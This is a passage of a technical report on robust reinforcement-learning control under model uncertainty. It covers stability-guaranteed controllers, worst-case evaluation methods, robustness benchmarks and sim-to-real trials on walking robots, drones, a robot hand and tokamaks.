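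The trainable part of the controller is a *recurrent equilibrium network*. A formula computes its weights from free parameters so that the network is always contracting and, if desired, satisfies a chosen Lipschitz bound. The simplest example is x′ = tanh(θ)x, which is stable for every value of θ. Training can therefore use unconstrained optimization, and every policy it tries is stable.

Barbara and colleagues prove that the closed loop is contracting and Lipschitz if the starting controller already makes it so, the estimator is itself contracting and Lipschitz, and the estimator reproduces the machine's dynamics exactly. This guarantee no longer holds when there are unknown disturbances. In their counterexample, the system is x′ = 0.5 sin(x) + u + d, and the trainable part of the controller multiplies the innovation by 10. The loop is contracting when d = 0, but with a constant d of 1 it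 settles into different motions depending on where it starts. The state still stays bounded as long as the disturbances do.

They tested the method in two simulations. In one, an electromagnet holds a ball at a height of 5 centimetres, and the controller measures position and current but not velocity. In the other, a motor swings up and balances a pendulum on a rotating arm, and the controller measures only the two angles. For comparison, they trained an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. They also combined its output with the starting controller's command, but the LSTM had no stability guarantee.

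All the policies trained with a starting controller had a much lower control cost than that controller alone, and the best matched a nonlinear planner that uses the exact model. The stable network had a lower control cost than the LSTM on the magnet, and the LSTM did slightly better on the pendulum. The stability guarantee therefore reduced performance little or not at all in these tests. Much of the performance came from the starting controller, though. Networks trained without one took far longer to train and ended up worse than the starting controller alone. The simulations included unknown noise, which the contraction theorem does not cover.

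Barbara and colleagues measured robustness by computing the small sensor errors that would do the most damage. On the pendulum, the starting controller and the LSTM were both very sensitive to these errors. Tighter Lipschitz bounds generally made the policies more robust but worse in normal operation. The exception was the tightest bound on the pendulum, 25, which made the policy worse in normal operation and also less robust. The bound applies only to the network, not to the whole control loop, so the designer has to tune it by experiment.

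### The price of a guarantee when data are scarce

Umenberger and Schön (2018), in *Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis*, compared controllers designed with and without a stability guarantee on linear systems with a fully visible state. Without control, the fastest-growing motion in each system grew by 2 to 3 per cent per step. From 50 recordings of six steps each, they computed a region containing the true A and B with 95 per cent probability. They then drew 5,000 new models from the region and counted how many each controller failed to stabilise.

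The designs were:

- LQR on the best-fitting model, with no protection;
- the lowest average cost over 100 sampled models, all of which the controller must stabilise, an approach close to domain randomization for linear systems;
- the same with a *common Lyapunov function*, explained below;
- the lowest worst-case cost, with a robust stability condition.

| States | LQR on best fit | Average over samples | Common Lyapunov function | Worst case |
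|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 0.10% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 58% | 0.18% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 82% | 0.24% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 94% | 0.27% | 0% | 0%, but no controller found in 46% of trials |

The figures are median shares of unstable models over 50 trials. LQR on the best fit becomes useless as a robust design as the number of states grows. The worst-case design is safe whenever it exists, but with 12 states the optimisation often has no solution. One reason is that the worst-case design describes the uncertainty by two numbers, the largest error in A and the largest error in B, so it includes many models that the data rule out.

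A Lyapunov function is a measure of the state's size that falls at every step. If a single quadratic Lyapunov function works for every sampled model, the controller also stabilises every mixture of those models. Checking the samples separately does not guarantee this. For example, the closed-loop matrices [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] and [0.5, 0; 2, 0.5] are both stable, with eigenvalues of 0.5, but their average is unstable, with an eigenvalue of 1.5. The controllers that used a common function stabilised all the new models, including those with 12 states. However, the requirement is strict, and these controllers performed worse on the true system than those that only had to stabilise each sample.

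With only five recordings, the robust methods usually failed to find a stabilising controller for the three-state system, while averaging over samples succeeded in most trials. Umenberger and Schön found the same pattern on a real rotary pendulum, where the worst-case design had no solution with few recordings. The averaging method balanced the pendulum with smaller commands and needed very few recordings to reach its best performance. Least-squares policy iteration, a reinforcement learning method without a stability constraint, never balanced it with the same data.

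## Measuring worst-case performance

A controller that stabilizes every model in the uncertainty set can still perform badly on some of them, and the training returns do not measure how badly. Domain randomization gives an average return over the models, and an adversary trained alongside the controller may have converged to a weak attack. After training, the designer has to estimate the robust value by searching the uncertainty set again for the model on which the final policy performs worst.

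### The procedure

1. Write down the uncertainty set, and whether the model can change during a run, before looking at any test results.
2. Freeze the policy's weights. A policy with memory still updates that memory during each run and starts from the same reset state as in training.
3. Search the set for models with low returns, and keep the lowest 20.
4. Run the policy on those 20 again with new random seeds, and pick the lowest.
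5. Run the policy many more times on that one model, again with new seeds. The average of these runs is the worst-case return to report.
6. Beside it, report the average return over the whole set, the nominal return and the number of models searched.

Average performance can distinguish between policies with the same worst-case performance. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes choosing, among such policies, one that also performs as well as possible under less hostile conditions. Worst-case performance can reveal failures that are not apparent from the average, such as policy A's crashes in the earlier thrust-loss example.

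An incomplete search can only overestimate a policy's worst-case performance, because it may miss the true worst model. Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) describes the worst case over all models as a guaranteed lower bound on performance in the true model. This holds if the true model is in the set and the minimum is exact, as it is when Galesloot and colleagues verify every model in a finite list. The lowest return found by a simulator search is instead an upper bound on the robust value, apart from sampling noise, and gives no guarantee for models the search didn't try.

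### Grids, random draws, black-box search and a new adversary

Suppose a drone has four uncertain parameters: payload, thrust loss, motor delay and sensor delay. The frozen policy crashes only when all four are in the worst tenth of their ranges, a region that makes up 1/10,000 of the uncertainty set.

A *grid* with ten levels for each of the four parameters, including both limits, has 10,000 models, and exactly one of them is in the bad region. With 20 five-second runs per model, the test takes 50 million simulated steps, or about 25 batches if 8,192 drones run in parallel, as they did for Saj and colleagues. Two more parameters would multiply the number of steps by 100.

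The placement of the levels also matters. Policy A crashes at thrust losses above 38 per cent. A five-level grid that uses the midpoints of equal intervals tests losses of 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 per cent and misses the crash. Testing only the 16 corners of the four-parameter set would find the crash with very little computation, but the worst model is not always at a corner. For example, a load hanging from a fixed point swings about 0.7 times a second on a half-metre cable and about 0.5 times a second on a one-metre cable. If the controller amplifies motion at 0.6 swings a second, the worst cable length is about 0.7 metres, and testing only the two limits misses it.

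The number of draws that *random sampling* needs depends on the share of the set that is bad, not on the number of parameters. If that share is p, the chance that n independent draws all miss the bad part is (1 − p)ⁿ. When 1 per cent of the range is bad, 100 draws miss it 37 per cent of the time, and 299 draws cut that chance to 5 per cent. In general, a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad region takes about 3/p draws. For the four-parameter corner, that is about 30,000 draws, three times as many as the grid needed.

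Random draws give a statistical guarantee that a grid cannot. After 299 draws, and ignoring noise in the returns, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the models have a return below the lowest one observed. That percentage is measured under the sampling distribution, so the draws should cover the set evenly. The guarantee does not limit how low the returns can be for the remaining models.

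*Black-box search* uses the returns to decide which model to test next. A simple version starts from the randomly drawn models with the lowest returns, tests models near them, moves to the one with the lowest return and repeats with smaller steps. Suppose the drone's return falls steadily as each of its four parameters moves towards its bad limit. Searching one parameter at a time, with ten levels each, then finds the worst combination in 40 tests, while a full grid needs 10,000.

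The search does no better than random draws where the return is flat. Policy A, for example, returns 300 at every loss up to 38 per cent and 0 at higher losses, so the return doesn't show which changes to the model bring the policy closer to a crash. A quantity that changes before the crash, such as the largest tilt or position error during the run, can guide the search instead. The designer should also start the search from several models, because a single search can stop at one that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the set.

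A *newly trained adversary* suits uncertainty that changes during a run. If the wind can blow from either of two directions at each of 250 steps, there are about 10⁷⁵ possible sequences, too many for a grid to cover. But when the policy is fixed, finding the worst sequence is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the adversary. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) evaluates fixed policies this way. In each round, its algorithm uses samples from a set of base models to estimate how much each of the adversary's choices would reduce the agent's return.

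The adversary should receive the full state of the machine and the contents of the policy's memory, because the policy's next command depends on both. As in training, several adversaries with different random starts are safer than one. The designer should also check whether training them twice as long lowers the policy's return further. For a constant fault such as the bent blade, searching over constant parameter values is the better test.

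These methods work well together. A designer who can test 1,000 models could start with the 16 corners and 300 random draws, then use the remaining tests for searches that start from the models with the lowest results so far. A comparison of two policies needs a separate search for each, with the same number of tests, because the worst model for one is often not the worst for the other.

### Noise in the lowest return

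The search compares noisy estimates of a policy's return. If the return has a standard deviation of 50 across runs, averaging 20 runs per model gives each estimate a standard error of 50/√20, or about 11.

Suppose also that the search covers 1,000 models and the policy's true return is 300 on all of them. The lowest of 1,000 independent estimates is on average 3.2 standard errors below the true value, so the estimated worst case is about 264. Both the 36-point loss and the choice of "worst" model are due to chance. Step 5 of the procedure removes the bias because luck in the search runs doesn't affect the new runs. With 1,000 new runs, the standard error falls to 1.6.

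Noise can also hide a model that is worse. If one of the 1,000 models is 10 points worse than the others, it has the lowest estimate only about 1 per cent of the time. A model that is 50 points worse has the lowest estimate about 88 per cent of the time and is among the lowest 20 about 99 per cent of the time, so the procedure keeps 20 candidates. Detecting smaller differences takes more runs per model.

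Giving every model the same random gusts, sensor errors and starting positions improves the comparison with less computation than adding runs. Two models then share much of their random variation, and the shared part cancels when the designer compares them. If three quarters of the variance is shared, the standard error of the difference halves. Achieving the same reduction with independent conditions would take four times as many runs.

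Picking the policy with the highest estimated return creates the opposite bias. If 20 equally good policies come from different training seeds, the highest of their estimated returns is on average 1.9 standard errors too high. The chosen policy therefore needs new evaluation runs too. A designer who wants to judge the training method rather than one controller should report results for all 20 policies.

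### Exact evaluation and the optimality gap

For small discrete models, a computer can find the worst case without sampling. Krale, Bovy and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* that evaluating a policy requires finding the worst case that the uncertain model allows, which is hard to compute. Their method turns the evaluation into an equivalent MDP and was accurate in their experiments.

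The agent's problem is partially observable, but nature's is fully observable if nature sees both the hidden state and the contents of the agent's memory. Together these include everything that affects the future, so standard methods for fully observable problems apply.

The size of the new problem depends on the policy's memory. The Aircraft problem from earlier has 13,552 states, so a nine-node controller gives about 122,000 combinations of state and node. If the policy's memory is not limited, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the run.

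A policy's optimality gap is the difference between its robust value and the best robust value any policy can achieve. Computing that best value is generally infeasible, but an upper bound on it also bounds the gap. If a policy guarantees 60 and no policy can guarantee more than 65, the gap is at most 5.

The usual way to get an upper bound is to give the agent more information than it will have. In lecture slides, Poupart (2013) derives two bounds for ordinary POMDPs from this idea:

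- The *QMDP bound* is the return that the QMDP teacher from earlier expects, on its assumption that the state becomes visible after one step.
- The *fast informed bound* assumes that the agent learns each state one step late. This is less information, so the bound is never higher than QMDP's.

Suppose a hidden coin lands on a random side at each step, and the agent earns 1 point for guessing the side correctly. There is no sensor, and the discount factor is 0.9. Any guess is right half the time, so the best possible expected return is 5. QMDP assumes that every guess after the first will be right, which gives 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. The fast informed bound gives exactly 5, because knowing the previous side does not help predict the next one.

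Krale and colleagues extend two well-known upper bounds from POMDPs to robust POMDPs, and find that they make solid baselines for judging a policy.

Such bounds are weakest when information is hard to get. In the landing problem from earlier, a drone that learned the pad's condition for certain after one look would lose only 1 point, so QMDP gives an upper bound of −1 on the return. With a camera accuracy between 0.6 and 0.9, the rule that decides after one reading guarantees −9, so the bound shows only that this rule is within 8 points of optimal. The fast informed bound is no better here. It assumes the drone learns the pad's condition one step late, which is as good as seeing it immediately because the condition does not change.

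No policy's worst-case return can exceed the best possible return on any single model in the set. In the model where the camera's accuracy is 0.6, no policy returns more than −9. Deciding after one reading guarantees at least −9 on every model, so its optimality gap is zero.

The same argument gives a practical check for larger machines. The designer trains a specialist on only the worst model that the search found, then compares it with the robust policy on that model. If the specialist does little better, the robust policy has little room for improvement. If the specialist does much better, a better robust policy may exist, although it would also have to work on every other model. The specialist's return only estimates the bound, because its training may have stopped short of the optimum.

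Krale and colleagues also examine the test problems. For some robust POMDPs, a designer can find an optimal policy by considering only a small subset of nature's possible strategies. In the landing problem, for example, low accuracy is worst whatever the drone does, so solving the ordinary POMDP with accuracy 0.6 also solves the robust problem. A method that ignores uncertainty but happens to train on that model would look perfectly robust.

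They therefore built three benchmarks that can be solved only when nature has a rich set of strategies, and their experiments confirmed that assuming a naive opponent does not solve them. A designer can apply the same test to any benchmark by training ordinary policies on the nominal model, each extreme model and random models. If any of these policies matches the robust method's worst-case return, the benchmark cannot show whether the robust method works.

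Tighter bounds take longer to compute, but they can still make a solver faster overall. In *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025) found that their new upper bounds speed up leading solvers for ordinary POMDPs on a wide range of problems.

### The sensor error a policy can tolerate

So far the designer has chosen an uncertainty set and then measured the policy against it. This can be difficult for sensors, because the designer may not know how far a camera's calibration, for example, will drift. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a policy and the largest acceptable loss of return, and computes how far the sensor probabilities can move from their nominal values before the loss exceeds that limit. The designer can then compare this distance with calibration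 data. One of the paper's motivating examples is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system whose designers used an approximate sensor model and QMDP.

The tolerance is a single number δ. Every observation probability may rise or fall by up to δ, and all of them may change at once. The algorithm finds the largest safe δ by bisection:

1. Calculate the policy's return with the nominal sensors.
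2. Take the δ halfway between the largest value known to be safe and the smallest known to be unsafe.
3. Calculate the policy's worst return over all sensors within δ. If the loss is acceptable, this δ is safe, and otherwise it is unsafe.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the two values are close enough, and return the safe one.

Bisection works because a larger δ only adds sensor models to the set, so the worst case cannot improve. Ten rounds narrow the range of δ from a width of 1 to about 0.001.

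Kraske and colleagues illustrate the method with a rover that must reach a target, either through a corridor that may contain impassable sand or by a longer, safe route. The rover can cross sand that is large-grained and smooth or small-grained and angular. It measures the grain size, then the texture, and enters the corridor if the two readings form a passable combination.

Suppose each reading is right with probability 0.9 and the sand is large and angular, so the corridor is impassable. The rover gets stuck when exactly one reading is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. With δ = 0.1, the result depends on whether the sensor error is fixed or changing:

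- If it is fixed, nature does best by lowering both accuracies to 0.8. The rover gets stuck with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.
- If it can depend on earlier readings, nature makes the texture sensor worse after a correct size reading and almost perfect after a wrong one. In the second case, an accurate texture reading completes the wrong combination. The probability rises to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36.

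If the designer accepts at most a 0.38 chance of getting stuck, the rover tolerates a δ of 0.155 when the error is fixed and 0.113 when it can change. The tolerance for a changing error is never larger than for a fixed one, so it is a safe estimate for both cases. It is also easier to compute. For a finite-state controller, Kraske and colleagues prove that letting the error depend on the full history instead of the current memory node makes the worst case no worse, and the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For a fixed error, it can grow exponentially. Their implementations handle problems with tens of thousands of states, but they use close approximations of the worst-case values, while the proofs assume exact ones.

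A single δ for all sensors can hide which sensor matters. If only the texture sensor drifts, and by a fixed amount, the rover tolerates a δ of 0.25 instead of 0.155. Repeating the calculation for each sensor separately shows where better calibration would help most.

The definition also fails to cover observations with zero nominal probability. They keep zero probability for every δ, because the controller may have no rule for a reading that its designer considered impossible. A sensor that is perfect in the nominal model therefore cannot deviate, and the algorithm would return the maximum tolerance of 1 even for a policy that depends entirely on that sensor. Before running the test, the designer should give every possible wrong reading a small nominal probability and define how the controller responds to it.

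### Benchmark suites

Published suites let researchers compare training methods on the same tasks. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) focuses on uncertain physical parameters. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers many more tasks and kinds of disturbance, and *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a library of ready-made training methods.

| | RRLS | Robust Gymnasium | RobustRLlib |
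|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 6 simulated robots | over 60, including robot arms, hands and teams of agents | movement, manipulation, navigation and driving, plus a humanoid and a vision-controlled robot |
| What changes | 1 to 3 physical parameters, or outside forces | observations, observed rewards, commands, the machine or its surroundings | the same, plus delays and the meaning or look of the scene |
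| How it changes | within a stated range | at random, by an adversary, or by a set shift | the same, plus changes over time and combinations |
| Main measure | worst case over the range | return under each disturbance | average over all disturbances |
| What the policy cannot see | the parameters | the parameters, and the exact state when sensors are noisy | the same, and the latest state when sensors are delayed |

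RRLS is the closest of the three to the robust control problem this report covers. Its parameter ranges are not rectangular, and some are very wide. For example, the humanoid's torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 16. Its baseline methods were tested with the parameters held constant during each run. The earlier comparison of IWOCS with M2TD3, RARL and domain randomization used tasks of this type.

Gu and colleagues found that existing methods, including those designed for robustness, often fall short on hard tasks even when only one part of the loop is disturbed. One of their adversaries is a large language model that receives a task description, the current state, and the reward, and returns a false state for the policy to act on.

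RobustRLlib has the broadest ranking. Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust and 6 standard methods under 220 disturbances, each at one of four severity levels. They trained every method with five random seeds and tested all methods on the same 20 episodes per disturbance. Scores are scaled so that two reference policies score 0 and 100. Robust methods outscored standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe, and both groups scored much lower as severity rose.

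The best method depended on the disturbance. Domain randomization with SAC did best when the dynamics changed or commands arrived late. ATLA-SA, which trains a policy against an adversary that corrupts its observations, did best when observations were disturbed and also when commands were disturbed, which it was not designed for. Across the library, methods did not reliably do best on the disturbances they target. Methods that train in a simulator generally improved more on their base algorithms than methods that learn from fixed recordings.

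These rankings use average scores, and ranking by worst case could give a different order. If all 220 disturbances counted equally, a method that dropped from 100 points to 0 on two of them would see its average fall by only 0.9 points, much less than the smallest lead of robust methods over standard ones. A designer who uses the library for robust control should therefore also compare each method's lowest score across disturbances.

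Combined disturbances are a harder test than single ones. Chen and colleagues applied several at once to the strongest simulator-trained method and the strongest recording-trained one, on a hopping robot and on an arm that pushes an object. Both methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores. Changes in dynamics did the most damage in both tasks. Delay was second for the hopper, reducing its score by about two thirds, and moving the goal was second for the arm, reducing its score by a quarter. Passing a separate test for each disturbance is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle them all at once, just as separate gain and phase margins do not cover simultaneous gain and phase errors.

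A policy can also earn a high return while breaking a safety limit. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, SPiDR, a method that penalises uncertain safety outcomes, and PPO with domain randomization both reached about 99.6 per cent performance. SPiDR kept 84 per cent of its episodes within the limit on joint movement, whereas PPO with domain randomization kept none.

The size of a disturbance is a poor predictor of how much it harms performance. Chen and colleagues tested a robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, controlled by a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into commands. Blurring the images at the highest level cut performance to 33 per cent of normal, although it changed the images by only 13 per cent. A change in brightness altered the images seven times as much as the blur but had almost no effect on performance. An uncertainty set defined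 only by the size of image changes would therefore include many harmless ones and could still be too narrow to include the blur.

None of the three suites is mainly a test of hidden state. In RRLS, the policy observes both positions and velocities, so it mainly has to infer the parameters. Each observation lists all positions before all velocities, so a designer can make the task much harder by dropping the second half of the list to hide the velocities, then train policies with memory on it. Noise and delay in the other two suites hide part of the state, but the reported scores do not isolate the value of memory. For example, ATLA-SA combines a recurrent network with a penalty for unstable decisions, so its lead on disturbed observations could come from either.

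### Signs of a misleading claim

A claim that a policy is robust deserves less trust when one or more of the following apply.

- The headline figure is an average over disturbances, or the test models are random draws from the training distribution. Either one can leave a rare failure almost invisible.
- The test adversary is the one from training.
- The report leaves out the number of models searched, or searched harder against the baselines than against the new method. A worst case from 100 models usually looks better than one from 10,000.
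- The worst-case figure comes from the same runs that selected the model, or the policy is the best of many seeds on the runs that selected it.
- The accuracy figures exclude crashed runs, as in the RAPO quadrotor test.
- The uncertainty set shrank after testing. Dropping a model that no policy can control is reasonable, but the specialist comparison should first show that no policy can.
- The claim does not specify whether nature sees the agent's action, which changed the worst-case return fivefold in the earlier example of Bovy and colleagues.
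- There is no specialist for comparison. A worst-case return of 60 is excellent if the best possible return on that model is 62, and poor if it is 120.
- The policy had better sensors in the test than it will have in use, or the runs were too short for a slow instability to matter.

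## Moving the controller to real hardware

A search of the uncertainty set can only find failures that the simulator can reproduce. Trials on the real machine can find others, but each run takes time and may break something, so published trials rarely exceed a few hundred runs. Four trials from 2026 cover a walking robot, a small drone, a robot hand and a fusion device.

### A walking robot on stairs and obstacles

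*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller trained for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot with 12 motors. The robot's sensors measure the joint angles and speeds, the rotation of the body and the direction of gravity, but not the robot's forward speed, the shape of the ground or the forces on the feet.

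Training used 8,192 simulated robots on seven kinds of terrain. The simulator varied friction between 0.5 and 1.5, payload between −1 and 1 kilogram, motor strength between 80 and 120 per cent of nominal, and delay up to 20 milliseconds. A teacher with access to the hidden quantities trained alongside the student, which received only the last five observations. The student then controlled the real robot without further training.

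| Controller | Sideways pulls of 80–100 N | Steps of a tiled staircase | 30 cm obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 18/20 | 85/85 | 17/20 |
| Robot's built-in learned controller | 5/20 | 85/85 | 0/20 |
| Best of three other published methods | 11/20 | 24/85 | 0/20 |

The middle column counts steps climbed, so it does not represent 85 independent trials. The tiles had a friction coefficient of 0.38, below the training range, yet the new policy climbed them all. The built-in controller also climbed them all but took 17 seconds longer. Two of the three other methods had trained only for speeds up to 1 metre per second, half the new policy's limit, so that comparison is a little uneven.

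Wu and colleagues chose their policy by its score in MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one they trained in. To check the choice, they measured the real robot with motion-capture cameras. MuJoCo's predictions of how well the robot followed speed commands were off by 0.056 on average, and the training simulator's by 0.088. For joint limits and motor power, the errors were 0.012 and 0.033. They ran this check on a policy that had trained well but transferred badly, so it mainly shows that testing in a second simulator can reveal a bad candidate.

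Success is lower when the robot must also sense its surroundings. In *UEREBot* (2026), a quadruped that had to reach a goal while dodging fast obstacles succeeded in 64 to 75 per cent of 200 real trials, depending on the measure. The paper attributes the drop in success from simulation partly to noisy, missing and briefly blocked obstacle readings, and partly to more complex ground contact.

### A drone with an unknown payload

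Saj and colleagues flew their 31.5-gram drone using only its onboard sensors. The controller was not given the payload's weight or position, the motor wear or the battery state. They first trained a policy that received the true external force and torque as input, then trained a recurrent network to estimate both from the last 64 readings, including the electrical signals to the motors. The table gives the position error in centimetres while hovering.

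| Controller | No payload | 7.5% of weight | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the nominal model | 7.4 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| Domain randomization, no estimator | 11.1 | not flown | not flown | not flown |
| Adaptive, given the calculated force | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Adaptive, with the estimator | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The domain-randomized controller oscillated so badly without a payload that the researchers judged it unsafe to fly with one. The payloads were within its training range, since it had trained with random forces of up to 0.1 newtons and the heaviest payload weighs 0.077 newtons. Saj and colleagues think that training against large random forces at every step made it overreact to sensor noise. This one failure doesn't show that domain randomization transfers badly in general, and the walking robot's policy also trained on randomized models.

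The estimator did better than the calculated force in three of the four columns. The researchers calculated that force from slightly inaccurate values for the payload's weight and position. Each condition has only one error figure and no measure of spread, so differences of a centimetre may be due to chance.

Eschmann and colleagues tested a wider range of machines, flying one policy on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On a figure-eight flown in 5.5 seconds, the error ranged from 17 to 29 centimetres. One quadrotor also flew outdoors in wind of 7 metres per second with gusts of 10. In the test closest to the bent blade, they replaced one, two or three propellers with mismatched ones. The policy still followed trajectories, although it had trained only on simulated drones with four identical propellers.

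Another option is to keep training during flight. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), a quadrotor whose mass had risen from 190 to 260 grams hovered in wind after two or three policy updates.

### A robot hand assembling parts

In *Play2Perfect* (2026), a policy trained in simulation controlled a real robot hand that picked up parts, turned them and fitted them together. A camera tracker gave the policy the position and orientation of each part. The main uncertainties were the tracker's errors and the behaviour of the parts in contact.

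The hand inserted a part in all 10 attempts with 10 millimetres of clearance, in 9 of 10 with 2 millimetres and in 6 of 10 with half a millimetre. In a two-step beam assembly, 16 of 20 attempts completed the first step and 12 of those 16 completed the second, so the second step succeeded 75 per cent of the time and the whole task 60 per cent. Over all tasks, 42 of 60 runs succeeded. Of the 18 failures, six happened because the hand ran out of time, eight because it dropped the part and four because it lost track of the part.

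*ContactExplorer* (2026) includes a real-robot baseline for a different task, in which a hand has to uncover an object in a pile and move it to a goal. The new training method completed the task in 10 of 30 trials and uncovered the object in 23. Without its exploration reward, the same method completed the task in 1 of 30 trials and uncovered the object in 11.

Controllers can succeed at tight clearances on real hardware. *InsertAnything* (2026), which uses force feedback, reports 95 per cent success on eight real insertion tasks absent from training, with clearances down to 0.02 millimetres. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) reports 93.3 per cent over four tasks, only 2.7 points below its result in simulation. Its method ties camera and force signals to the robot's own joint measurements, which transfer more reliably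 from simulation to hardware.

### The vertical position of a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnets. A vertically stretched plasma performs better, but without control any vertical displacement grows exponentially. In one campaign of 251 discharges on the EXL-50U tokamak, 38 per cent ended in a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical displacement caused 77 per cent of those losses.

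Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a policy that observes only the measured vertical position and sets the voltage on one coil. They trained it with PPO for 100,000 steps on a model of one earlier discharge. The model has 386 state variables, mostly currents in the surrounding metal.

The policy controlled the plasma for a short window in more than ten discharges, and it remained stable in all of them. The baseline was the tokamak's usual PID controller, which sets its command from the error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. In seven discharges, Xing and colleagues compared 100 milliseconds of PID control with the next 100 milliseconds under the policy. Both typically had average errors of 1 to 5 millimetres, and the policy used less voltage every time. PID always came first,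 so any steady change in the plasma affects the comparison. The comparison covers only 0.7 seconds per controller, far too little to show whether the policy would prevent loss of the plasma.

The main failure came in a longer window, when the plasma current began to ramp down. The position drifted and the oscillations grew, because the plasma no longer responded as it had before. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the same limit on another tokamak, where control became less precise outside the range over which the designers had varied plasma and coil conditions in training.

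### What the uncertainty set leaves out

Eschmann and colleagues found that delays in the flight software hampered transfer much more than errors in parameters such as mass and friction. Those errors had little effect, although designers usually think of such parameters first. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026), a simulation study, concludes that a better wind model would add little, and that the remaining gap between simulation and hardware comes from the motors, propellers, sensor noise and estimation delay.

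Delay can destabilise a loop that tolerates large errors of other kinds. In the one-coordinate LQR example, x′ = x + u with u = −0.618x, the loop stays stable even if commands are three times too strong. If the reading is one step old, the position oscillates, but the oscillation shrinks by about 21 per cent per step. If the reading is two steps old, the position oscillates for ever with a period of ten steps, and at three steps the oscillation grows. An uncertainty set that covers only command strength would not include these delays.

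In the logs, delay appears as a steady oscillation because each correction arrives after the error has changed. To measure the delay, the designer sends a sudden command and times the first response. The simulator can reproduce it by storing recent readings in a queue and giving the policy an old one, with the queue length drawn at random once per run. The policy should also remember its own commands. In the example, the present position is the two-step-old reading plus the last two commands, apart from noise, so the policy can use them to compensate for the delay.

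Actuators also respond more slowly and less exactly than simple simulators assume. Saj and colleagues give their simulated motors a time constant of 30 milliseconds, which means that a motor completes only 49 per cent of a commanded speed change within one 20-millisecond control step. In a plot of commanded against measured motor speed or torque:

- lag rounds off every sudden change;
- a torque limit flattens the peaks;
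- backlash, or play in the gears, leaves a gap with no motion whenever the direction reverses;
- a draining battery makes the command needed for hovering creep upwards over minutes.

Each effect has a simple model whose constants the designer can fit and then randomize. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) does this for a five-fingered hand without torque sensors. It measures how motor current relates to joint torque while the joints are almost still, then randomizes the motor limits, friction and backlash in training.

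Contact is harder because the simulator's equations may themselves be wrong. Simulators usually treat objects as rigid and simplify their shapes, and a policy can learn to exploit the resulting errors. *Closing the Reality Gap* describes simulated hands that learn precarious two-finger pinches because the simulated friction is unrealistic. The paper changes the task by dropping simulated objects into an upturned palm, so the hand learns to enclose them.

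In the logs, errors from the simulator's contact model begin when the robot touches something. If a part jams, it stops moving while the motor current climbs. If a foot slips, the joints move but the body doesn't. Randomizing friction, bounciness and the position of the target hole prepares the controller for errors in those values, and testing in a second simulator with different contact equations may reveal errors in the equations.

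Sensor errors are rarely independent from one reading to the next. Xing and colleagues ran the tokamak's PID controller in their simulator and compared the result with the real discharge. With a perfect simulated sensor, the simulated plasma swung widely or escaped, whereas the real plasma only oscillated. The simulation matched the discharge much better after they multiplied the simulated reading by 2.3 and added noise in which each error kept 80 per cent of the previous one. With noise this correlated, averaging many readings reduces the error only as much as averaging one-ninth as many independent readings, so a policy trained with independent noise would rely too heavily on averages.

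Slow drift shows up as a reading that wanders while the machine is still, or as a growing gap between the readings of two sensors that measure the same thing. The simulator should therefore include a constant offset drawn once per run, a slow random walk, or both.

Training data can also be cleaner than the measurements the controller will receive. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, trained a policy for the DIII-D tokamak on 25 models learned from about 18,000 past discharges, using one model per run. Those records contained smooth profiles that software had reconstructed afterwards, but the live policy received noisier real-time estimates. Sonker and colleagues therefore increased the noise in training until simulated performance began to fall. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak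 Plasma Control* (2026) instead converts the reconstructed signals into the readings the real-time sensors would have given, and trains on those.

### A staged deployment

The designer can find most of these errors before the policy has full control of the machine.

1. Record the machine under its existing controller, with small test movements in every direction, and set some recordings aside for checking. Estimate the delay first, because an unmodelled delay distorts the other estimates.
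2. Run the same controller in the simulator and compare the result with the recordings. For an unstable machine, replaying only the recorded commands is useless, because tiny errors grow until the simulated path has nothing to do with the real one.
3. Refit the ranges so that they cover every fitted value, with some allowance for wear. Xing and colleagues needed a sensor gain of 2.3 for one discharge and 2.6 for another, so a range that fits only one of them is too narrow. Saj and colleagues used three short flights to find that their estimator reported a constant force on an undisturbed drone, which they then subtracted.
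4. Retrain, compute the stability margins and test the policy in a second simulator.
5. Connect the policy to the real sensors without letting it act, and log the commands it would have sent. This exposes sign errors, sudden jumps and readings outside the training range. It cannot expose instability, because the policy's commands do not yet affect the machine.
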